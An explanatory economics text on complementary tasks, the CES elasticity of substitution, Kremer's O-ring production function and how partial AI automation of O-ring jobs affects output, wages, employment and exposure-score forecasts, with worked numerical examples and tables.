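# Complementary Tasks and Weakest-Link Production under Partial Automation

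## Tasks, complements and the elasticity of substitution

Producing almost anything requires many different tasks, and doing more of one often does little to make up for a shortage of another. Economists call such tasks complements. This matters for artificial intelligence because machines tend to take over work one task at a time. While people still do some of the tasks at a human pace, those tasks can limit total output however fast the machines become. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, and forecasts of AI-driven growth differ partly because economists assume different values for it.

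Computing is the usual illustration. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that desktop computer users now have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, with no visible change when computers arrived. Jones's explanation is that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

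The steady 2% growth has another possible explanation. Electric lighting, the internal combustion engine and antibiotics did not shift the trend either, and the blog Conversable Economist (2026) raises the possibility that the economy needed all these inventions, including computers, just to keep growing at its old pace. If so, growth would have slowed without computers. Aggregate growth data alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Doing so requires a model of how tasks combine and an estimate of how easily one task replaces another.

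### Tasks and automation

A task is a piece of work needed for production. A person can do it, and so can a machine once the task is automated. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, give the example of a smartphone. Its production involves designing it, making the chip, battery, camera and screen, assembling the parts, checking the quality, tracking stock, and advertising, shipping and selling the phone. They trace this way of modelling production to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira, in which growth comes from innovations that move work from labour to capital.

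A task stays the same task when the method changes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, count tilling the soil as one task whether the farmer uses bare hands, an ox and plough or a GPS-guided tractor. Automation is the switch from people to machines within a task, and in their model its timing depends only on cost. A machine that works at a tenth of a person's speed still replaces the person if it rents for less than a tenth of the wage. The automated share, β, is the fraction of tasks that machines do.

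This definition of automation is narrower than everyday usage. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling, and a new inventory system may replace an older one, but in both cases the same kind of producer still does the task. Acemoglu and colleagues stress the distinction because the effects on workers differ. In their framework, improving machines at tasks they already do always raises wages, while automation always lowers labour's share of income and can lower the wages of the workers it displaces.

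### The CES formula

To get from a list of tasks to a quantity of output, most of this literature uses the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [α_1 Y_1^((σ−1)/σ) + α_2 Y_2^((σ−1)/σ) + … + α_n Y_n^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Y_j is the amount of task j done, α_j is that task's weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The weights sum to one. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define σ as the percentage by which a buyer with a fixed budget increases the relative quantity of an input when its relative price falls by 1%. If σ = 0.5, a 10% fall in an input's relative price raises its relative quantity by only about 5%. Inputs are complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one. Many papers write ρ for the exponent (σ−1)/σ, so a negative ρ means the inputs are complements.

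Three values of σ give familiar special cases:

- At σ = 0, known as Leontief production, inputs go together in fixed proportions and the scarcest one sets output. Trammell and Korinek's examples are left and right shoes, or one bicycle frame and two wheels. A third wheel is worth nothing at any price.
- At σ = 1 the formula above divides by zero, but its limit exists. It is the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = Y_1^α_1 × Y_2^α_2 × … × Y_n^α_n, a cousin of O-ring production, in which the qualities of tasks multiply.
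- As σ goes to infinity, output becomes the weighted sum of the tasks. They are perfect substitutes, and a buyer takes only whichever is cheaper for what it contributes.

The formula also determines each task's cost share, the fraction of total cost that goes to it. In a competitive market the price of a task equals its marginal product, meaning what one more unit of it adds to output. For the CES function that is α_j (Y/Y_j)^(1/σ). Multiplying by the quantity Y_j and dividing by total output Y gives

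s_j = α_j (Y_j/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so a task whose quantity grows faster than total output takes a shrinking share of cost. This happens because its price falls proportionally more than its relative quantity rises.

### Two tasks, one of them ten times more productive

Take two tasks with weights of one half, each done in the amount 1, so that output is also 1. (*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) describes a single job with the same two-task formula, putting a worker's skill at each task in place of the quantities.) Now let the first task become ten times more productive and leave the second alone. With σ = 0.5 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and output is 1/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The same calculation for other values gives:

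| σ | Output, first task ×10 | Output, first task ×100 | Ceiling on output | Cost share of first task at ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Leontief) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 9% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30.3 | none | 76% |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | none | 91% |

The same technical advance multiplies output by anything from 1 to 5.5, depending on σ. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 2. The first task contributes 0.5/Y_1 to the sum in the denominator, and as Y_1 grows without limit, that term goes to zero and output approaches 1/0.5 = 2. The first tenfold improvement delivers more than four fifths of the possible gain. The next one, to a hundredfold, raises output only from 1.82 to 1.98, while the first task's share of cost falls from 9% to 1%.

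Jones and Tonetti illustrate the same point with a formula that leaves out the weights. In their formula, if the amount of every other task becomes infinite, output equals the amount of the one scarce task, which would be 1 here rather than 2. The two versions differ only in units. Without weights, two tasks in the amount 1 initially yield 0.5, so an infinitely productive first task doubles output in either version.

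The example holds fixed the work that goes into the second task, but in practice workers shift their time between tasks. If a worker had spent half the day on each task and the first came to need no time, the worker could do twice as much of the second, and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. Reallocating labour in this way raises the ceiling but does not remove it.

### Why σ = 1 is the dividing line

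The exponent (σ−1)/σ changes sign at σ = 1. When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so a task's term in the formula shrinks toward zero as the task becomes abundant, and the terms for the other tasks limit total output. Every task is also essential, since doing none of it brings output to zero. When σ is above one, increasing a single task can raise output without limit, and production can continue without another task. With σ = 2 and the first task at ten, dropping the second task still leaves output at 2.5.

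The Cobb-Douglas case combines features of both. Every task is essential, but output has no ceiling. In the two-task example, each doubling of the first task multiplies output by about 1.4. Output therefore grows slowly, and a hundredfold increase requires a ten-thousandfold improvement in the first task.

How far σ lies below one matters as much as whether it is below one, so the claim that tasks are complements is weak without a value for σ. In the two-task example, the ceiling is about 1.3 at σ = 0.3 and 512 at σ = 0.9. A ceiling of 512 constrains very little over any normal planning horizon. A tenfold improvement at σ = 0.9 multiplies output by 2.9, close to the 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas.

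When an input becomes relatively plentiful, its share of spending falls if σ is below one, stays constant if σ equals one, and rises if σ is above one. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the first case historically with food, which took up more of people's budgets when it was scarcer, and the last with factory goods, which took spending away from handmade ones as they became plentiful. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, use σ = 1 in a model of European public finances. Every task then absorbs the same share of spending, so capital's share of a sector's costs equals the share of its tasks that machines do, no matter how cheap the machines get. Because σ affects spending shares, it can be measured from them, as with the income share of computers, which has fallen since 2000 even as computing spread.

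### Three elasticities that are easy to confuse

AI can replace people at a task even when tasks are complements, because one elasticity describes substitution between AI and people within a task and another describes substitution between tasks. For example, software may completely replace a bookkeeper at entering figures, but entering figures faster does not replace advising a client.

The σ in the formulas above is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues call it λ and assume it lies between zero and one.

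Models usually assume that a machine and a person are perfect substitutes within a single task, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is infinite. In Jones and Tonetti's notation, the amount of task i is ψ_k K_i + ψ_ℓ L_i, which is machines times their productivity plus workers times theirs, so the task does not need both. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) likewise assumes perfect substitution between AI agents and humans within the tasks that agents can do, with a separate elasticity across tasks. One objection is that machines need operators and workers need tools. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification, but reply that robots and computer-controlled machine tools run with little human involvement, and that programming and maintaining them are separate tasks, which remain labour-intensive. Whether the assumption is reasonable therefore depends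 largely on where one draws the boundaries between tasks. If a person has to check everything a machine produces, checking is a separate task, and it may well be the weak link, the task whose low output limits the total.

The elasticity between capital and labour in the whole economy is usually larger than σ. When wages rise, buyers shift somewhat toward tasks that machines do, and σ measures this response. Firms also switch to machines for borderline tasks that people had been doing only slightly more cheaply. In the decomposition of Acemoglu and colleagues, the economy-wide elasticity is the sum of these two responses. The second is large when the relative productivity of machines varies little from one task to the next, because a small rise in wages then shifts many tasks to machines.

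The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in aggregate data can be higher than σ, the elasticity between tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues report an example from Joachim Hubmer and Pascual Restrepo in which tasks are complements but the economy as a whole behaves like a Cobb-Douglas function of capital and labour, with an elasticity of one. That economy has no ceiling on output, but only because machines can do every task, some of them very badly, so more capital always lets them take over more tasks. Where machines cannot do some tasks at all, an aggregate estimate from a period when tasks were easily reassigned can lead readers to conclude wrongly that there is no ceiling. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of the capital–labour elasticity as an upper bound on σ. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a study of a period in which tasks could not be reassigned would recover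 σ itself.

### Partial and full automation

Automation is partial while some essential task still needs people, and full when none does. These differ in kind, as the two-task example shows. The elasticity of substitution, σ, affects how much output grows only when the two tasks improve unevenly. If both become ten times more productive, output rises tenfold at every value of σ, from Leontief to perfect substitutes.

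Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, analyses the change from partial to full automation of complex work made up of several steps. When machines take over some steps, demand for human work in the remaining ones rises, and the scarcity of that work limits further growth. Once machines can do all the steps, this limit disappears and demand for human work falls. People and machines go from being complements to being substitutes, and workers' share of output goes from rising to falling. In the terms used above, once no task is reserved for people, competition between people and machines depends on the high elasticity within tasks, and the low elasticity between tasks no longer supports wages.

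Economists disagree about which of these situations to model. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every group of workers has some tasks that no machine and no other group can do, which rules out full automation and keeps output finite. Trammell and Korinek, in the 2026 version of their review, treat full automation as a real possibility. They conclude that it would dramatically raise the growth rate even if it covered only the production of goods, since machines could then make more machines. Wages might rise or fall. They add that automation could remain partial if people choose to keep humans in some jobs, such as those of clergy or hospice nurses.

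## The O-ring production function: when the qualities of tasks multiply

The CES formula includes how much of each task people and machines do, but not how well they do it. Doing more of a task badly does not make up for the poor quality. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because cold weather at launch made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled this kind of failure with a production function in which the qualities of tasks multiply. Most of Kremer's examples are more ordinary. Clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and a company with excellent design, manufacturing and accounting can still fail because of bad marketing.

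### Quality as a share of value

In Kremer's model a product requires n tasks, and for simplicity one worker does each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that it can be expected to keep after that worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who works perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Workers make mistakes independently of each other, so the shares multiply and expected output is

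E(y) = k^α (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n) nB

Here k is capital, α is capital's share of income, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes mistakes.

Collins (2013), in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*, gives an example with ten tasks. If every worker has a q of 0.95, the product has 0.95^10, or about 60%, of its full value. If every worker has a q of 0.99, it has about 90%, so a small improvement in every worker's q raises the value a lot. Nine perfect workers and one who fails half the time produce half the full value.

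A firm can run as many copies of the process as it likes, but within one copy it cannot make up for low quality with extra people. Kremer's examples are advertising copywriters, chefs and quarterbacks, where two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. This assumption rules out a second person who checks the work and catches mistakes.

### Why workers of equal skill end up together

A firm chooses its capital and the skill of each worker to maximise revenue minus wages and the rent on capital. A slightly better worker at task i raises output at the rate

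∂y/∂q_i = (product of all the other q's) × nBk^α

In equilibrium this gain equals the extra wage the better worker earns. The gain is larger when the other workers are better, since its derivative with respect to the product of their skills, nBk^α, is positive. Because of this positive cross-derivative, firms that already have good workers outbid other firms for the next good one.

Suppose a product needs two tasks, and two workers have a q of 0.9 and two have a q of 0.5. A firm that employs one 0.9 worker gains 0.36 of a full-value product by hiring the other 0.9 worker instead of a 0.5 worker, while a firm that employs a 0.5 worker gains only 0.20. So the two strong workers end up together, and the two firms produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, compared with 0.90 if each had one strong and one weak worker.

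The result reverses when one worker can stand in for another. Kremer mentions an aircraft with a backup pilot, where it is best to pair the most skilled pilot with the least skilled. With the same four skill levels, two mixed crews complete an average of 1.90 flights out of two, because a crew fails only when both pilots do. Putting the two strong pilots in one crew and the two weak pilots in the other lowers the average to 1.74.

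Once all workers in a firm have the same q, the wage must rise with skill at the rate dw/dq = nq^(n−1)Bk^α. The firm also rents capital until the last unit earns its rental rate r, which gives k = (αq^n nB/r)^(1/(1−α)). Better workers use more capital because they waste less of it. Substituting this k into the wage equation and integrating gives

w(q) = (1−α) q^n B k^α

The constant of integration is zero because competition eliminates profits. The n workers together receive a share 1−α of output, and the owners of capital receive the rest.

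### How small skill differences become large income differences

Skill affects the wage directly through q^n and indirectly through the extra capital. Together, these effects make the wage proportional to q^(n/(1−α)). With ten tasks and a capital share of one third, the wage is proportional to the fifteenth power of q. Workers with a q of 0.99 are about 4% more skilled than workers with a q of 0.95. With the same capital they produce 51% more, and once capital adjusts they earn 86% more.

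Kremer mainly applied the model to the income gap between rich and poor countries. At the time, US income per person was about 20 times that of Bangladesh after adjusting for prices. If income rises with the fifteenth power of skill, a 22% difference in skill at each task would account for that gap. Capital alone is a less plausible explanation. Kremer cites a calculation by Robert Lucas that, if capital explained the whole income gap between the United States and India, an extra unit of it would produce 58 times as much in India as in the United States. Investors would then have had a strong reason to move their money to India. In the O-ring model they lack that reason, because capital earns more alongside workers who make fewer mistakes.

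In Kremer's explanation of why average skill differs between countries, employers see skill only imperfectly, for instance through a test score. They judge applicants partly by the average skill of the population, so education raises a person's wage more when other people are educated too. Small differences in taxes or schooling can therefore grow into large differences in skill, and two identical countries can end up with different levels of skill.

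Bottlenecks have a similar effect. If the q of every worker in machine maintenance and accounting halves, output falls by 75%. The reward for skill in every other task also falls by 75%, which weakens the incentive to study.

Charles Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, objects that the large income gaps come from an arbitrary choice of exponents. Suppose five tasks always succeed in a rich country and succeed half the time in a poor one. Kremer's formula then gives a 32-fold income gap. If each q has an exponent of one fifth, complete failure at any task still ruins the product, but the gap is only twofold.

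Kremer's exponents follow from probability when any mistake ruins the product and mistakes are independent. If five steps each succeed half the time, all five will succeed in one attempt out of 32 on average. The objection that the exponents are arbitrary is stronger where mistakes only reduce a product's value, since two flaws in a shirt may lower its value only slightly more than one. Kremer accepts that smaller exponents may suit some industries. Workers of similar skill would still work together, but a given difference in skill would create a smaller difference in income.

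The number of tasks is also hard to determine. Kremer notes that a waiter's job could be counted as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting payment) with a q of about 0.99 each. Output is the same either way. A claim that "small" skill differences explain large income gaps therefore needs a measure of skill at each task, which the income figures do not provide.

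### Quality complements and quantity complements

The O-ring function works differently from a CES function with a very low elasticity of substitution, but the two are easy to confuse because one bad task can hold down output in both. The table compares them for ten equally weighted tasks. The numbers are qualities for the O-ring column and quantities for the others, with 1 as the starting level.

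| Ten tasks | O-ring | Leontief (σ = 0) | CES, σ = 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.5, the rest at 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Two at 0.5, the rest at 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| All at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One at 10, the rest at 1 | not possible | 1 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

O-ring and Leontief production give the same output when only one task is done badly. When several are, output is lower under O-ring production because the losses compound, whereas Leontief output depends only on the worst task.

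The product form is algebraically Cobb-Douglas, with exponents that add up to n instead of one. The form itself sets no ceiling on output, so if one q could rise from 1 to 10, output would rise tenfold. The ceiling exists because q is a share of maximum value and cannot exceed one. Multiplying the smallest q by other numbers no greater than one cannot increase it, so the product never exceeds the smallest q. In the paper's section on education, Kremer adds random variation to skill, which allows q to exceed one and removes this ceiling.

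The two forms also differ in how improving a strong task affects output. In the O-ring function, raising one task's q from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 10% to output, even if another task is at 0.5. Under Leontief, the same improvement adds nothing while the other task stays at 0.5. The weakest task matters most in O-ring production because it has the most room to improve. Raising a task from 0.5 to 1 doubles output, while raising one from 0.95 to 1 adds about 5%.

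Charles Jones's *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2010) describes Kremer's inputs as combining in Leontief fashion, and instead uses a CES formula so that the degree of complementarity can vary. The Leontief description is compatible with Kremer's multiplication because the first applies to the quantities of inputs and the second to their qualities. A shuttle needs a complete set of parts, and extra engines cannot replace missing seals, so quantities combine in fixed proportions. Given a complete set, the probabilities that each part works multiply. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* calls such tasks quality complements, and uses them to study a worker whose time shifts to the remaining tasks as machines take over others.

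The ceiling on quality also applies only to the value of each product. A firm can still make more products by running the process more often if it can find enough workers and capital. A shortage of workers for one task would instead limit the number of products.

### The order and number of tasks

Kremer's basic model treats all tasks as simultaneous, so a mistake in any one of them puts the whole product at risk. In many processes, however, workers can spot a defect and stop before wasting more effort on the product. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if their work was acceptable.

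In this sequential version, a worker at stage i receives an unfinished good worth p_(i−1) and turns it into one worth p_i with probability q. Otherwise the good is lost. If capital plays no role and firms make no profit, the wage is

w(q) = q p_i − p_(i−1)

An extra unit of q is worth p_i, which is higher at later stages because more work has already gone into the product. Suppose a worker with a q of 0.99 is at an early stage, where the product is worth 10 once the stage is finished, and a worker with a q of 0.90 is at a late stage, where it is worth 100. Swapping them loses 0.9 on average at the early stage and gains 9 at the late one. The best workers therefore go to the late stages, and the workers in a chain no longer all have equal skill.

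Producers can also choose how many tasks to perform. A farmer can scatter seeds and wait, or build terraces, irrigate, raise seedlings and apply fertiliser. Longer processes can create more value but have more steps that can go wrong. In Kremer's model the best number of tasks, n, satisfies −log q = B′(n)/B(n), where B(n) is the value of output per task when nobody makes mistakes. Workers with a q of 0.95 should take on another task only if it raises that value by at least about 5%. For workers with a q of 0.99 the threshold is about 1%, so they use more complex methods. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) builds on the same multiplicative form to explain which economies can make which products.

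### Kremer's stylised facts and later tests

Kremer supports the theory with ten stylised facts, meaning broad patterns in economic data. Three concern matching:

- Firms in the same industry hire at different skill levels and sell products of different quality.
- Pay in different occupations within a firm moves together, so secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.
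- Firms turn some applicants away instead of offering everyone a wage that reflects their expected output.

Wages that rise steeply with skill account for two more, the enormous income gaps between countries and the long upper tail of the income distribution. The sequential version accounts for the large share of farming and other primary production in poor countries, and for the high pay of people who work with expensive inputs, such as diamond cutters. The choice of n accounts for the last three: rich countries specialise in complicated products, their firms are larger, and larger firms pay more.

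These facts are weak evidence for multiplication in particular. Kremer says that each may have several causes and relies on all ten together. But the ten are not independent, since several describe the same tendency of skilled people to work together. And the two about firm size support the model only if we assume that processes with more tasks employ more workers.

Yu and Orazem (2008), in *Human Capital, Complex Technologies, Firm Size and Wages*, tested several of the predictions together in one market, using surveys of employees on US hog farms from 1995, 2000 and 2005. Hog farming suits the theory because one lapse in hygiene can destroy a herd. Workers with more skill tended to be on larger farms that used more technologies, and they earned more. The smallest farms used an average of three of the eight technologies in the surveys, and the largest used 5.6. This pattern supports the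 predicted sorting, but it would also occur if large farms simply had more equipment that skilled people use well, and the surveys did not measure whether mistakes multiply.

*Production and Learning in Teams*, by Herkenhoff, Lise and colleagues, provides more direct evidence on coworkers. It estimates that a more knowledgeable worker adds more to output when colleagues are also knowledgeable, which is Kremer's positive cross-derivative. This property is enough to explain matching, but many functions besides a product have it, including CES functions with constant returns.

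Other studies find that the pattern varies by industry. *Skill complementarity in production technology* (Stoyanov and Zubanov, 2021) finds that firms in some Danish manufacturing industries profit from hiring workers of similar ability, while in others a wider mix of skill goes with higher productivity. *Testing the O-Ring theory using data from the English Premier League* (Szymanski and Wilkinson, 2016) uses transfer fees to measure footballers' expected productivity. It finds that the most expensive players had the largest effect on matches and the cheapest had little effect, whereas in an O-ring process improving the weakest player would add the most.

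### Jobs where mistakes matter less

In much work, unlike in Kremer's model, more workers can make up for lower skill. Two mediocre gardeners, for example, can do the work of one excellent gardener. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a sector for such work to Kremer's model to resolve a puzzle. Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko had found that national mathematics and science scores predict large differences in economic performance between countries. Yet immigrants to the United States from high-scoring countries earn only modestly more than other immigrants, whereas Kremer's model alone implies large pay gaps within countries too.

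In the Foolproof sector, workers of different skill are perfect substitutes and output is A·L^(1−α), where L is the number of workers weighted by their skill. A worker's pay there is proportional to q. Highly skilled workers, with skill q_h, can choose either sector, so they must earn the same in both:

(1−α) B k^α q_h^n = (1−α) A L^(−α) q_h

Skilled workers move into Foolproof jobs until the wage there falls to the O-ring level. Less skilled workers all take Foolproof jobs. Suppose skilled workers have a q of 1, less skilled workers have a q of 0.9, O-ring production has two tasks, and capital plays no role. A less skilled worker earns 90% of the skilled wage in a Foolproof job but would earn 81% of it in an O-ring firm with equally skilled colleagues.

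Suppose the best workers in a second country have a q of 0.9. They earn 81% of what the best workers in the first country earn, whichever sector they choose. With ten tasks they would earn only 35%, but a 10% skill difference within either country would still reduce pay by only 10%. Returns to skill can therefore be modest within a country even when O-ring effects between countries are strong.

The result requires some skilled workers to remain in Foolproof jobs. If less skilled workers are so numerous that they push the Foolproof wage below the O-ring wage, all the skilled workers leave Foolproof jobs and the pay gap widens. If less skilled workers are even more numerous, some of them form their own O-ring firms at a lower level of quality.

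Garett Jones also argues that income gaps between countries should be even larger than in Kremer's model, because low skill pushes workers out of the O-ring sector. The working paper's equations do not support this. Both sectors pay the same share of output in wages, so when skilled workers earn the same in both, moving between them does not change their average output. A simulation in the paper gives a 32-fold income gap, but Jones chose the number of tasks, 3.8, to produce that figure and based the range of skills on contested estimates of national IQ.

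The wage mechanism does not depend on that simulation. It implies that pay in ordinary services depends on productivity in fragile industries, which is how Jones explains why barbers earn more in Britain than in India. Collins (2013) points out in *O-ring and foolproof sectors* that the mechanism also means an extra low-skilled worker can add to output without lowering anyone's productivity in the O-ring sector.

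Weak links also matter less when there is more than one way to make something. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin give the example of spaceflight in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a discussion of Kremer's paper. Different launch systems have different weak links, so a fault in one need not stop all launches. They think O-ring logic is strongest for individual workers, still important within firms, and weaker for whole economies, which have more time and more ways to reorganise.

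## What happens when part of an O-ring job is automated

In Kremer's basic model, every task has its own worker. In most jobs, however, one person divides the day among many tasks, so a machine that takes over one of them leaves more time for the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Their model multiplies task qualities together, as Kremer's does, but makes the quality of each task depend on the time the worker spends on it.

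Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the equations. In a job of n tasks, a worker who spends h_s hours on task s does it with quality a × h_s, where a is the worker's productivity. For a rent of r, the firm can have a machine do the task instead, with a fixed quality θ. The tasks are all alike, so the worker divides the total hours, h, evenly among those that remain. When the firm automates k tasks, output changes from (ah/n)^n to

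θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k)

### One task out of ten

Take a job with ten tasks, and let m be the quality of the machine's work relative to the worker's old quality. Once a machine does one task, the worker has 10/9 as much time for each of the other nine and does each of them 10/9 as well. This multiplies output by

m × (10/9)^9 ≈ 2.6m

A machine as good as the worker (m = 1) raises output 2.6-fold. A worse machine still raises output as long as m is above 0.39.

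The example uses the functional form that Imas gives for the paper, but leaves out the rent. That form makes output so sensitive to time that doubling the worker's hours would multiply it by 2^10, or 1,024, and few jobs are like that. If quality rose with the square root of time, automating one task would multiply output by only 1.6m. If instead each quality had an exponent of one tenth, in line with Charles Jones's objection to Kremer's exponents, a machine with m = 1 would raise output by 10%, about what one would expect from freeing a tenth of the day.

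The model also lets quality grow without limit, whereas Kremer's q cannot exceed one. Under that limit, a worker with a q of 0.95 at each of the nine remaining tasks could raise output by at most 59%, by doing them all perfectly.

### Why firms may automate several tasks at once

Gans and Goldfarb first show that automating one task changes the return to automating others. The table shows this for the ten-task job, with the original output set to 1. The last column subtracts a rent of 2 for each machine.

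| Tasks automated | Output, m = 1 | Output, m = 0.81 | Output minus rent, m = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 11.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 39.1 | 11.0 | −1.0 |
| 7 | 37.0 | 8.5 | −5.5 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 1.5 | −16.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | −19.9 |

At m = 1, the first machine adds 1.6 to output and the fifth adds 10.6, because the fifth multiplies a much larger output. A seventh machine would lower output. With six machines in place, the worker has 2.5 times as long for each remaining task and does each one 2.5 times as well as before, so a machine that only matches the worker's original quality is now worse than the worker. Comparing a machine with a person at one task therefore does not show whether the firm should buy the machine.

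Second, firms may automate tasks in bundles even when machines improve smoothly. In the example, at m = 0.80, the added output would not cover the rent however many machines the firm used, so it automates nothing. At m = 0.81, it automates four tasks at once. A firm that tried one machine at a time would stop after the first, which adds 1.1 to output but costs 2 in rent.

Bundling depends more on the functional form than the focus mechanism does. If the exponents were one tenth, each additional machine with m = 1 would add slightly less than the one before, so the firm would have no reason to buy several together.

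### Pay under partial automation

Third, labour income can rise while machines take over part of the job. A 10% improvement in any remaining task still adds 10% to output, but output is now larger. In the ten-task job, automating one task multiplies the value of an extra hour of work by 2.3m. This is slightly less than the increase in output because the extra hour now improves nine tasks instead of ten.

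Whether the worker gets a raise also depends on how easily the firm can find someone else for the remaining tasks. If many people can do them equally well, competition among applicants will hold the wage down.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers when this would make the job better and when it would only mean fewer workers. In the ten-task example with m = 1, automating nine tasks raises output tenfold, but an extra hour of work is worth exactly what it was before automation. Wages would be more likely to rise if the machines were better at those tasks than the worker had been.

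### Demand for the extra output

Higher output per worker can reduce employment even if it raises pay. In Imas's example, a firm has ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. But if lower prices attract enough new customers, the firm hires more workers.

If wages stay the same and the price falls in line with labour cost per unit, higher output per worker raises employment when the elasticity of demand is above one and reduces it when the elasticity is below one. At an elasticity of one, a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 1%. A 2.6-fold rise in output per worker reduces employment by 38% when the elasticity is 0.5 and increases it 2.6-fold when the elasticity is 2.

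Much of the gain from automating part of an O-ring job is in quality, and customers may value better work differently from more work. Gans's example is a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents. Clients may welcome more careful advice on strategy, or they may need fewer lawyers.

### Why exposure scores can mislead

Forecasts of job losses often start from exposure scores, which measure how many of an occupation's tasks AI could affect. In the best-known example, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of US workers, and at least 50% of tasks for about 19%. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Imas stresses that Eloundou and colleagues did not mean that exposed jobs would disappear, although many readers interpreted the scores that way.

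An exposure score that adds up the tasks machines can do gives each task the same effect, regardless of the others. In the ten-task job, the score rises by ten points with each such task, but the firm still needs the worker until all ten tasks are automated. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that scores of this kind overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

That conclusion depends on demand. If a machine with m = 1 takes over one task and customers want no more output than before, the firm needs 61% fewer workers. The score implies a loss of only 10% of the work, so it understates displacement in this case.

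Imas argues that scores also understate the risk in jobs built around one or two tasks, such as long-haul trucking. A truck driver has a lower score than a management consultant, but a firm that automates driving no longer needs the driver. The consultant has at least seven or eight complementary tasks, so automating slide preparation leaves more time for clients. Jobs as narrow as trucking may be rare. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped work into 38 kinds of task and used a language model to estimate how workers divide their time. In only 2% of occupations did one kind of task take up more than half of workers' time.

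Scores also leave out the order of tasks. Order matters because firms tend to automate neighbouring steps together, as *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found. The scores often disagree, too. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review in which different methods often led to contradictory conclusions.

Exposure scores still contain some information. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records of millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, so workers in the same occupation can have very different outcomes despite sharing a score.

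### Evidence that workers shift their effort

If workers can move their time to other tasks, AI that affects a few tasks heavily should eliminate fewer jobs than AI that affects all of them moderately. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job postings, all linked to publicly traded companies. The researchers used a language model to extract more than a million descriptions of AI applications from the profiles of employees who build them. They matched these applications to about 20,000 standard task descriptions by similarity of meaning.

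For each occupation in each firm, they calculated the average exposure of its tasks and the variance of exposure across tasks, which measures how concentrated the exposure is. A customer service chatbot affects most of an agent's tasks, so average exposure is high and concentration is low. Software that files expense reports affects only one task, so exposure is concentrated and workers have more time for their other tasks.

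Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in many ways, so Hampole and colleagues used firms' hiring from 2005 to 2009 to isolate the effect of AI. Some firms had long recruited from universities whose graduates later went into AI work, which made AI cheaper for those firms to adopt.

An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. The same increase in concentration raised the share by about 7.5%. Firms also asked for skills related to exposed tasks about 2% less often for each standard deviation of exposure.

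Faster growth at firms that adopted AI offset much of the remaining loss. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed occupations. With firm growth included, the exposed occupations' share of total employment rose slightly.

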